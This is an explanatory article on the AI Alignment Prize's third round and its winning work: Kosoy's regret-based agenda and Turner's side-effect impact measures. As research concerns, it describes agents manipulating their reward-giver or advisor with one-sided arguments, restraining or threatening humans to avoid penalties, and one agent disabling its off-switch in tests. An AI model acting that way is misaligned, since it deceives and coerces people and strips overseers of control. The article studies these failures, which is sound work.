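# The AI Alignment Prize's third round (2018): the winning work, the final round and why the prize ended

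## How the prize worked and what the third round awarded

The AI Alignment Prize was a small contest for writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially ones more capable than humans, pursue the goals people intend. It ran four rounds between November 2017 and January 2019. Vladimir Slepnev and Zvi Mowshowitz, two writers on the web forum LessWrong, organised it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded it. Anyone could enter by posting work publicly and submitting a link. The third round closed on 30 June 2018. Its two winners were Vanessa Kosoy, for a research agenda built on the mathematical theory of learning, and Alexander Turner, for two posts on how to stop an AI system from causing changes its task did not call for.

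Both winners drew on the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment so as to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number that arrives after each step, such as the points in a video game. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has seen so far. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, a common way to score a policy is the expected value of

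r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Learning, in this setting, means finding a policy with a high score.

Alignment is a problem because designers have to choose what earns reward, and the measure they choose is a stand-in for what they want. A cleaning robot rewarded for every gram of dust it sucks up can do very well by emptying its bag onto the carpet and starting again. With a weak robot this is a nuisance, and the designers fix the reward. The prize was about systems that might be too capable for anyone to correct afterwards.

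### The organisers and their rules

Slepnev did most of the public-facing work. Five of the six contest posts listed in LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* were published under his account, cousin_it. He had earlier worked on decision theory. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a paper on when computer programs can safely cooperate with each other, cites his unpublished draft on the same subject.

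*A kind of 'Magic'*, a Fortune profile by Hackett and Roberts (2020), describes Mowshowitz as a champion player of the card game Magic: The Gathering who had worked at the trading firm Jane Street and then run MetaMed, a short-lived medical research startup. In March 2018, when second-round entries were arriving more slowly than first-round ones had, he asked for more on his blog.

Christiano worked on alignment at the AI company OpenAI and was already funding other people's research on the side. Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, set out a plan to give about $120,000 that year to independent researchers, at $10,000 per month of full-time work, and kept the money separate from his employers. Part of the plan resembled a prize. After a grant ended, the researcher could ask Christiano how much he would have paid for the results in hindsight, and then sell him up to half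 of the credit at that valuation. In his example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months, he values what she produced at $300,000, and she sells 30% of the credit for $90,000, which pays for her next stretch of work. He hoped that arrangements like this would lead to better prizes in future. He set out the plan in August, and by November he was funding a prize.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) opened the first round on 3 November with a pool of $5,000. Entries had to contain novel ideas about alignment and be published for the first time between that day and 31 December. They could be any length and could be technical, philosophical or strategic. The organisers excluded general AI research and work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems, though they considered the latter understudied. They promised to award the money to between one and five winners, with at least $2,500 for first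 place.

To give entrants ideas, the rules linked to a list of topics, apparently Christiano's *AI alignment topics*. It defines alignment a little more broadly, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", and lists about twenty open questions. These include how to build simple models of the alignment problem that researchers can study formally, and how to make sharper arguments about which approaches will fail.

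The organisers answered other questions about the rules in the comments. When a professional alignment researcher asked whether it would be better to leave the contest to newcomers, they replied that they certainly did not want to exclude experts. Co-authors could enter together, and a person could submit several ideas but win only once per round. A paper arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought could also qualify.

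The organisers also offered feedback on early entries so that authors could improve them before the deadline. Slepnev gave most people much the same advice, which was to build on things whose workings we understand, such as mathematics or computer science, because nobody yet knows how to break down notions like desire or empathy. One commenter pointed out that early posts gave later entrants ideas to borrow, so anyone who wanted to win had a reason to hold back, which was bad for the discussion the prize was meant to encourage. The commenter suggested that Christiano say publicly that he would give early authors credit when others built on their work.

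Judging was openly subjective, and Christiano made the final decision. At least at the start, the organisers, Slepnev and Mowshowitz, read and assessed the entries. When a commenter asked whether they were the judges, the answer was "Organizing and judging", with a hint that they might bring in others if things went well. No organisation backed the prize or had any formal tie to it.

### The first two rounds

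In response to more than 40 entries, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) tripled the pool to $15,000 and named six winners, one more than their own limit. First prize, $5,000, went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, for *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimises for it, and Garrabrant's post classifies the ways this can happen. The other five winners got $2,000 each. They included Kosoy, who won for mathematical results on agents that can hand decisions over to an advisor.

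When a commenter asked for links to all the entries, the organisers replied that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention to the winners alone. The winning posts by Garrabrant, Kosoy and Alex Mennen did get some attention when MIRI (2018) listed them among the research updates in its January newsletter.

The second round ran from 15 January to 1 April 2018 under the same rules and drew 37 entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) again paid $15,000, though they had planned to pay $10,000. Tom Everitt, of the Australian National University and the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, of the same university, shared the first prize of $5,000 for *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners*, a long paper on how a reinforcement learning agent's aims can diverge from its designers' aims. Garrabrant came second. Kosoy came fourth and won $2,000 for a mathematical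 treatment of quantilization, a way of limiting how hard an agent optimises.

A growing share of the prize money went to people with research posts. In the first round, two of the six winners, John Maxwell and Alex Mennen, had no affiliation and received $4,000 between them. In the second round, the only unaffiliated winner was Alex Zhu, who won the fifth prize of $1,000.

### The third round

The post that named the second-round winners also opened the third round, "largely under the same rules as before". The minimum pool stayed at $10,000 and the minimum first prize at $5,000. Under the new eligibility window, authors could submit anything they had posted publicly between 1 January and 30 June 2018, provided they had not already submitted it to an earlier round. The window included the whole of the second round, so somebody who had published in February without entering could still compete.

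On 15 July Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported entries from 12 participants and named two winners. Kosoy received $7,500 for *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, which brought her total from the three rounds to $11,500. Turner, who had not won before, received $2,500 for *Worrying About the Vase: Whitelisting* and *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. The two awards totalled the guaranteed $10,000, whereas in both earlier rounds the organisers had awarded more than they announced.

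The record does not show who judged the third or fourth round. The rules for the first two rounds gave Christiano the final judgment, and he probably still had it in the third, which kept most of the same rules. But the July announcement mentions him only as the funder, and it defines the "we" who praise the winning entries as Mowshowitz and Slepnev, whereas Christiano had co-signed the first-round results. One commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's January 2019 *Announcement* of the last results refers to "all three people involved in this prize", but this could mean that Christiano judged the last two rounds or that he only paid for them.

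### The four rounds side by side

| Round | Submission period | Results | Received | Prizes | Pool announced | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov – 31 Dec 2017 | 15 Jan 2018 | over 40 entries | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 Jan – 1 Apr 2018 | 16 Apr 2018 | 37 entries | 5 (to 6 people) | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 Apr – 30 Jun 2018 | 15 Jul 2018 | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
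| 4 | 15 Jul – 31 Dec 2018 | 20 Jan 2019 | 10 entries | 4 (to 5 people) | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | | | | 17 | $35,000 | $60,000 |

The dates of the results are in universal time, so the third round seems to open a day before the post that announced it. The announced prize pools for rounds two to four were minimums.

The LessWrong wiki page puts the total at $50,000, but the four payouts it lists ($15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000) add up to $60,000. The individual prizes in the organisers' own announcements also add up to $60,000, so the lower figure looks like an addition error.

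The "Received" column mixes entries, which the organisers counted in the first two rounds, with participants, which they counted in the third. A participant could send in several pieces, and many did. In the comments under the April announcement alone, five people put forward eleven pieces. Turner offered his two posts, one entrant offered three short pieces on decision theory and optimisation, and another offered a proposal for simulating AI accidents and two essays on slowing the race to build AI. If those five were among the 12, and each of the other seven sent at least one piece, the third round received at least 18 pieces. The wiki page calls all four figures "entries", although the fall from 37 to 12 compares entries with participants.

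Comparing the second round's 37 entries with the third round's 12 participants may still be roughly fair, because a second-round entry could already contain several pieces. Garrabrant offered four posts and asked the organisers to pick among them, and they accepted all four as his entry. If they treated everyone that way, the 37 entries came from about 37 people, and interest fell by about two thirds. If they counted each piece separately, the comparison is with the third round's 18 or more pieces, and interest fell by up to a half. The length of the round doesn't explain the drop, since both rounds took submissions for eleven weeks.

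## First prize: Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda

Kosoy's winning essay outlines a research programme, and she says at the start that it proves no new theorems. Its central claim is that a solution to alignment must be based on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, whose guarantees would mostly be upper limits on regret. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses because it did not know its environment from the start. If the reward measures what people want, a proof that regret stays small is also, to some extent, a proof of alignment.

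Kosoy demands proof because developers may get only one attempt. Experiments on weaker systems are of limited help, since without a theory it is very hard to know which results carry over to stronger ones. Given the stakes, she thinks only time pressure from less careful projects could justify settling for less than the most reliable design. She does not expect everything to be proved. Facts about humans and the physical universe would have to be measured, with cautious error margins, and a finished system could use unproven heuristics as long as their failure made it less capable but not less safe.

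Kosoy's agenda depends on a theory of intelligence being possible. A commenter objected that the human brain looks like a collection of tricks that evolution found by trial and error. Kosoy replied that humans evolved for a prehistoric environment yet landed on the moon, which would be very surprising if each trick solved only its own problem. A reply to this proposed a middle view, that intelligence is a large collection of tricks that each help a little with many tasks. Kosoy found this plausible, but guessed that only a few of the tricks matter for the broad properties her theory describes.

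### Regret and traps

Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ, which keeps the total between 0 and 1 if each reward is in that range. Regret is the highest possible expected total in an environment minus the agent's expected total.

A machine has two levers, one of which pays 1 at every pull while the other pays nothing. An agent that doesn't know which is which can try one and, if it pays nothing, switch to the other for good, losing a single reward. If either lever is equally likely to be the one that pays, the agent's expected regret is (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 when γ is 0.99 and goes to zero as γ approaches 1. A set of environments is learnable when a single agent's regret goes to zero in this way in all of them.

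A trap is an action that causes a large loss which no later action can undo. Kosoy's example in the comments has two buttons. One sends you to heaven and the other to hell, nothing shows which, and if you press neither within a minute you go to hell anyway. Let heaven pay 1 at every step forever and hell pay 0, with even odds. Suppose the agent presses button A with probability p. If A leads to heaven, the agent's regret is 1 − p. If B does, its regret is p. The average is

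½(1 − p) + ½p = ½

for every p. The discount factor has dropped out, so a longer future doesn't help, and whatever the agent learns after pressing comes too late.

Kosoy pointed out that, oddly, regret in this example depends on whether the uncertainty is counted as the agent's ignorance or as randomness in the environment. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is which, there is only one environment, and an agent that knows everything about it except how the coin will land also scores ½ on average. Regret is then zero and, formally, there is no trap.

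Traps rule out any guarantee that covers all environments. Marcus Hutter, one of the second-round winners, had earlier defined an idealised agent called AIXI, which considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. Those environments include pairs like the two buttons, so no agent, including AIXI, can have vanishing regret across all of them. Kosoy (2019) observed in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier guarantees either assumed that no mistake was fatal or divided time into episodes and disregarded mistakes made in earlier ones. Some of the algorithms with these guarantees explore at random and eventually fall into every trap they encounter, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in surgery.

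### Handing control to an advisor

Kosoy's proposed answer was delegative reinforcement learning, and her earlier work on it had won a first-round prize. At each step the agent either acts or hands control to an advisor, a human who can tell which actions are dangerous. The agent learns from what the advisor does.

In the two-button example, the agent delegates its only choice to the advisor, who presses the right button, and regret falls from ½ to 0. Kosoy's 2019 paper has a better example, in which the agent faces the choice repeatedly and can learn to act without the advisor. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 each time, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent delegates once and sees the advisor choose a. A competent advisor would never choose a in the second environment, so the agent rules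 out that environment and takes a by itself from then on.

The proof assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that, in every situation, it has more than some fixed probability, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run. Since ε can be small, the advisor may spend most of the time on harmless but useless actions. An agent that always delegated would do no better, so it has to learn to act alone.

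The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It picks one at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It updates its probabilities as it goes and discards hypotheses that become too unlikely.

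Kosoy proved that the regret of this agent is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^¼, and that the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^−¼. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on regret falls by a factor of ten and the agent needs about ten times as many delegations. But the limit also grows with the number of hypotheses, as N^1.5. Regret can never exceed 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below 1. With a thousand hypotheses, and ignoring the other factors, that requires 1 − γ to be below 10⁻¹⁸. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely with occasional help, but its limit on regret is far too loose to be usable.

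Kosoy wanted the same method to deal with corruption. For example, an agent might manipulate the person who gives it rewards, after which a high reward no longer means that anything good has happened. She treats entering such a state as falling into a trap.

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI, asked in the comments why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists. To know which actions are catastrophic, the advisor has to understand what the AI is doing, which would be a problem if the AI were building a nuclear reactor and the advisor didn't know how reactors work. People who act sensibly on their own may not know what to do when they have to take over halfway through someone else's plan.

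Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. The agent may only do what the advisor might have done, so it would have to keep up the diary too. If the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, the AI would have to write that explanation. Taylor thought this was essentially the same as requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy didn't really dispute that, but she liked that transparency would follow from the setup without a separate technique. She added the diary to the essay and noted that it still needed a formal analysis.

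The diary leaves the matter unsettled. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, later asked about an advisor who fails to recognise that a gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot. Kosoy answered that the AI could not build anything the advisor didn't understand. But she conceded that it could write down every argument the advisor might have come up with for a plan, and none of the arguments against it.

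### Whether the world allows guarantees

Taylor also doubted that regret bounds were the right goal for an AI that makes decisions on behalf of a whole civilisation. This discussion grew out of the essay's question of how humanity has managed without an advisor if agents need one to avoid traps. Kosoy tentatively answered that the world is fairly forgiving. A single person or small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap, so each human life is a bit like an episode after which the next generation starts again.

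Taylor replied that people had dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear weapons by thinking ahead, and that trial and error would have been a terrible way to find out about either. Kosoy said she counted thinking ahead as learning, since she used the word for any process that starts without knowing its environment. She wanted to describe worlds in which an agent can pick up the knowledge it needs before it reaches a trap.

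Taylor did not object to studying such worlds, but she did not expect ours to be one. She pointed out that an agent that picks hypotheses at random will sometimes pick a bad one. If it assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, it has a 5% chance of starting a war each time it picks. Kosoy thought the agent would presumably discard that hypothesis before acting on it, though she said this still had to be formalised.

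Taylor proposed instead to give the agent good initial probabilities, have it maximise expected utility, and accept that no guarantee covers every environment. Kosoy worried that such an agent could be paralysed. If it thinks lifting its left arm might well send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and never finds out otherwise. She also felt that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents do well in the actual world. Taylor answered that evolution had selected, from many sets of initial assumptions, one that worked.

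They hardly disagreed about the two buttons themselves, since no policy does better than ½ without outside knowledge. They disagreed about how much of the real world resembles the buttons, which no one can settle with a theorem.

### Worlds more complex than the agent

The guarantee for delegation also assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. The agent must be able to compute with a hypothesis to use it, so the hypothesis must be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent, along with other people and machines, so it must be more complex than the agent. For example, if one agent, Alice, simulates another agent, Bob, who is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends.

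Kosoy's remedy was to use incomplete models. An incomplete model is a set Φ of environments that agree on some things and differ on everything the model leaves open. A robot could divide a room into a hundred squares, for instance, and leave open where exactly in each square it stands. The agent puts no probabilities on the environments within the set. It chooses the policy π whose worst expected reward is highest:

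max over π of ( min over μ in Φ of E[U | μ, π] )

Here μ is an environment, and U is the total discounted reward.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with two slot-machine arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new probabilities each round. A cautious agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, so it plays the second arm and can count on an average of at least 0.4. An agent that treated all values in the ranges as equally likely would make the same choice. But if the first arm's upper limit were 0.95, its average would be 0.625, against 0.6 for the second arm. The averaging agent would then switch to the first arm, while the cautious agent would stay with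 the second.

Regret therefore needs a new definition, which compares the agent with someone who knows which incomplete model is true and plays for the best guaranteed result, rather than with someone who knows the exact environment. In the case above, that standard is 0.4 per round. The agent can exceed it if the environment is more favorable than the worst case.

### Learning what people value

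The research described so far takes the AI's reward as given, but a large part of the essay is about how an AI could learn what people want. People could write their values down or hand out rewards, but human values are hard to specify and a reward signal can be corrupted. They could also demonstrate what they want, but a demonstration only shows what the person is able to do. Kosoy imagines turning down a $100 bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov. An AI that could beat him could not tell from her refusal whether she expects to lose, dislikes chess or has no use for the money.

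Her own proposal, "learning by teaching", tries to get around this by letting the human learn from the AI. It involves two people: an operator, who acts in the world, and an advisor, who here advises the operator. The AI can watch them both or take over either role. When it gives advice, it can see whether the operator changes course. Suppose the operator's task is to match up the points of two networks so that their connections coincide, which the operator often can't do. The AI can suggest answers to several tasks the operator might have in mind and see which one the operator accepts. This relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have found. Bad advice might corrupt the operator, so the AI would first have to learn from the two humans which advice is safe, much as it does with delegation.

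### The award and the agenda's later course

Mowshowitz and Slepnev found the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject and full of promising ideas for future research. They most valued Kosoy's explanation of why she was working on these problems, which was concrete enough for others to disagree with productively. The exchange with Taylor is a fair example of such disagreement.

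Incomplete models were developed further than the essay's other ideas. In August 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, turned them into a theory called infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presented it as a way to handle worlds that match none of an agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel now send beginners to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 introduction by Brittany Gelb. The theory added a rule for learning from observations. If the agent discarded everything that did not happen, the worst case might change after an observation and the agent might abandon a good plan. So for each environment the agent records the reward it would have received in the cases that did not occur, and counts that reward when it looks for the worst case.

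Kosoy's April 2023 status report kept the 2018 philosophy but listed more problems. The list still included traps, as well as password games, in which an agent gets a reward only after it enters the right string of digits. No mistake in such a game is irreversible, but a password of 20 binary digits takes about half a million attempts on average, so even without traps a simple environment can take extremely long to learn. The report also described a new candidate method for alignment, in which an AI works out a person's goals from a mathematical description of the person and then pursues them more effectively. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time.

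Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), added proofs of regret bounds for repeated choices among arms when the agent has only incomplete models. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the approach to a much wider range of problems. The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the agenda as active under *Theory*, with six papers.

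Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which remains small, and is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. Her undated appeal on the funding site Manifund, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists her and Appel as the whole team, reports spending about $400,000 in the past year, and asks for money to hire a third researcher. The appeal raised nothing, though by October 2026 Vinayak Pathak was also publishing under CORAL's name.

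In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues tested the first working infra-Bayesian agent on a problem with traps. The agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward more often, but in risky worlds it also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent was better protected against badly wrong beliefs. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, against about 610 for an ordinary agent that put the risk at 1%. An ordinary agent with the correct probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, against 0.4 for an ordinary agent with the correct probability.

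In 2018 Kosoy planned to establish first what agents can learn at all, and then what they can learn with realistic computing power. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) reached that second stage for one special case. It describes an agent that runs in a reasonable time and whose total regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The paper also proves that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect that no fast algorithm exists for them. The arms in these problems stay the same from round to round, whatever the agent does, so there are no traps and the result does not help with the two buttons.

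## Second prize: Alexander Turner's work on limiting side effects

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, began *Worrying about the Vase* with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read 2016 list of research problems. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because a detour takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward.

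The broken vase is a side effect, a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would also have to think of the carpet, the cat and everything else in the room. An impact measure is a more general penalty, applied on top of the agent's reward, for changing the world too much or in the wrong ways.

The simplest impact measure would penalise any difference between the world and how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This would penalise good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalised for leaving it intact. It does best to save the vase, collect the reward and then break it. Turner took this example from Victoria Krakovna, another researcher on side effects, and added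 one in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved.

### How whitelisting works

Turner's alternative was a whitelist, a list of permitted changes from one kind of object to another. The agent receives a penalty for any other change. The designers don't have to foresee what could go wrong, and the agent can learn the list from examples of acceptable behaviour, such as videos.

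An agent with a camera can't be certain what it is looking at, so it keeps a set of probabilities for each object. A robot might start out 80% sure that the object in front of it is a vase, with 10% each for a lamp and a pile of shards. It drives straight ahead, looks again, and now gives 10% to the vase, 10% to the lamp and 80% to the shards. A probability of 0.7 has moved from "vase" to "shards". If that change is not on the list, the penalty is 0.7 times a weight the designers choose. If the weight is 1 and a detour reduces the reward by only 0.2, the robot takes the detour.

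Each entry on the whitelist permits a change in one direction only. The designers can permit "shards to vase", so that a robot may mend things, without permitting the reverse. If they forget an entry, the agent misses an opportunity but, in Turner's view, does not become unsafe. The whitelist would also penalise some ways of cheating, such as painting red tiles blue when the task is to find a path of blue tiles.

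Since kinds of object are a coarse measure, Turner also sketched a version in which each object is a point in a space where similar things lie close together. The penalty for changing an object from z₁ to z₂ is then the distance to the nearest permitted change:

min over permitted changes a → b of ( d(z₁, a) + d(z₂, b) )

A commenter doubted that permissions would carry over sensibly from one action to another. An agent that may paint a red tile blue should probably be free to paint a blue one red. But an AI that runs traffic lights should not assume that because it may turn a red light green, it may also turn a green one red. Turner agreed that he couldn't see how to get both cases right.

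### The grid-world test

Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds no larger than five by five squares. He compared two agents that used Q-learning, a standard technique in which an agent learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. Both agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking objects, but one also had a whitelist. Turner simulated an unreliable camera by setting the agents' confidence in each object's true kind to about 80%, with varying amounts of noise.

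The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. With a reasonable amount of noise, the whitelisting agent finished every level without breaking anything. With more noise, it failed to reach the goal in up to 10 of the 100 levels.

The ordinary agent's total is not very informative, since the agent had no reason to spare the vases. The whitelisting agent's result shows that the penalty can change behaviour without making the task impossible, at least when the world is already divided into labelled objects and all the damage consists of changed labels. Real rooms don't meet these conditions. As Turner describes the grids, the agent was also alone in them, so the tests could not reveal the flaw that worried him most.

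### Clinginess and the other weaknesses

Turner ended the post with a list of problems in rough order of difficulty. An agent might mistake an object that leaves its view for one that has vanished. It might do damage so slowly that it filters out the change as camera noise. Whitelisting cannot detect the loss of information, so an agent could pass a powerful magnet over a hard drive without penalty. If the agent came to regard a tiled floor as many separate tiles, it would no longer count ripping them up as a change.

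The worst problem was clinginess, an agent's tendency to stop other people, as well as itself, from causing penalised changes. The penalty applies no matter who breaks a vase, so if you are about to break one and the agent can stop you, it has a reason to do so. The plan with the lowest penalty may be to put everything in protective stasis. Turner could not say where an agent's responsibility should end. You can start a forest fire with a match, by talking somebody into it, or by accidentally setting off a long chain of events, and in each case there would have been no fire if you had acted differently. He called this "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures", and he meant everyone's, including his own.

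Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, found clinginess the most damning item on the list, because a safeguard should at least leave an aligned AI aligned, and this one would give it a motive to control everybody else. He also saw a dilemma over whether to penalize later effects. If the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent won't care that the vases fall over after it has finished. If it covers later effects too, the agent might cure a patient and then kill them, because a living patient would cause many unlisted changes.

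Demski objected more broadly to Turner's claim that whitelisting contributes to safety in the short and medium term. He feared that methods fit for cleaning robots would draw money and attention away from the dangers of very capable systems, and make people feel safer than they were. Turner pointed out that he had said in the post that he doubted the method would scale. He thought readers who came for a practical technique and then saw it fail might realise how deep the problem went. Demski later apologised for his tone but still thought researchers should present such work as exploration.

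Another commenter proposed penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner had considered this and thought it would help only partly, because people react to what an agent does. If the agent cures sick people, they get up and break things they would not otherwise have broken, and the agent is penalised for that, so it would still have a reason to keep them in stasis after curing them.

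A third objection was that impact measures may be unnecessary. The commenter argued that an AI can't carry out an instruction such as "make money" or "win this war" without large side effects, so it needs to understand in detail which effects people would accept, and once it does, it needs no separate penalty. Turner replied that he wanted a second line of defence, like an off-switch, in case the AI misunderstood human values. That is a sensible use for an impact measure, but it makes Demski's test harder to dismiss, because a clingy backup could do harm even when nothing else had gone wrong.

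### Who broke the vase?

Turner posted his second winning entry, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, on 30 June, the last day of the round. It tries to separate a machine's effects from those of the people around it. Let H be a human, M the machine, and π the policy that each follows. Comparing M's plan with inaction means penalising

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, M does nothing)

which is everything that happens under the plan minus everything that would have happened anyway. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left, and H, who could not have reached it before, decides to break it. With M inactive the vase survives, so M takes the blame for H's decision.

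Turner's solution makes the comparison at every step of the plan, using two simulations. In one, M follows the plan through the current step and then does nothing. In the other, it stops one step earlier. M penalises itself for effects that appear only in the first simulation, provided they also occur at the same moment when the whole plan runs. Turner needed the last condition because stopping halfway can itself cause damage. For example, pushing a vase off a table and catching it breaks nothing, but the vase breaks in a simulation where M stops before the catch.

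Turner concluded that M is now penalized for its own effects and not for H's, which removes its incentive to restrain H. He had to assume that M can perfectly predict the results of its actions and how people will respond.

However, M can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage. For example, it might threaten H until H breaks the vase. Turner could not distinguish this from a case where M does something harmless and H freely decides to break a vase without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. He thought the two faults might be opposite ends of one scale. An agent held responsible for everything people do has a reason to restrict them, while an agent held responsible for none of it is safe only if people can't be manipulated. The work left him slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise solution.

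A commenter found another gap. If M puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it a few steps later, the later comparisons all start with the vase already on the belt, so the breakage never counts as M's doing. Turner admitted that the post as written had this gap. He had meant both simulations to run long enough to include the smash, but he noticed the omission only after the deadline and did not feel comfortable correcting it then.

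When Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the award, they said they were "especially happy with the amount of good discussion these posts generated". They did not say whether whitelisting or the repair worked.

### From lists to attainable goals

In September 2018 Turner posted a different impact measure, attainable utility preservation, and in the fourth round Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded it a joint first prize. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave it a formal treatment. Besides its task, the agent receives a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward it could still collect under goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

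Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the agent maximises its task reward R after subtracting a scaled version of the penalty:

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. If the robot does nothing, it could collect 10 under the first and 6 under the second. If it breaks the vase, the first figure drops to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 16. Dividing the penalty by the scale and multiplying by λ, which the paper usually sets to 0.67, reduces the robot's reward for breaking the vase by about 0.25.

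Whitelisting tracks what happens to the objects around the agent, and designers have to specify both the kinds of object and the permitted changes. The newer method measures how much an action changes what the agent could go on to achieve, and it needs neither specification. It can work with random goals because breaking or jamming things interferes with many different goals at once. In the experiments, as few as five random goals were enough.

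The penalty counts gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent that expects people to switch it off could disable the switch, and so achieve far more, without penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The full version, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, passed all five tests. Two of them relate to the problems of 2018. In one, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. A variant that compared the world with one in which it had never acted rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. The full version, which compares acting with not acting at each step, rescued the vase and did not put it back. In the other, a variant that compared the world with its starting state showed clinginess by blocking a pallet that was already moving. The full version let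 the pallet pass. A simpler version, which learned by trial and error without a model, disabled its off-switch because it could not foresee the delayed effect of doing so.

The weight λ has to be chosen carefully, because the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and left every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the scaled penalty was exactly λ and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ.

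In October 2019 Turner rejected the premise behind whitelisting. He now held that an event is a big deal to people when it changes how well they can get what they want, and that the amount of change in the world is a poor guide to this. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously but matter to no one. Losing your keys or being stuck in a locked room doesn't turn any object into another kind of object, but it can ruin your day. He added that vase examples had led researchers to focus on the wrong question, and he partly blamed his own first post.

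The argument is persuasive about what people mean by impact, but it is weaker support for the penalty, which measures what the machine can achieve rather than what people can. The two often change together, since neither people nor the machine can use a smashed vase, but they don't have to.

### Later tests and the position in 2026

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved their experiments to SafeLife, a set of game worlds with billions of possible states, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Side effects here meant disturbing green patterns unrelated to the task. The agent had a single auxiliary goal, derived from a small neural network trained on random exploration. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

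| Task | Side effects, relative to the ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

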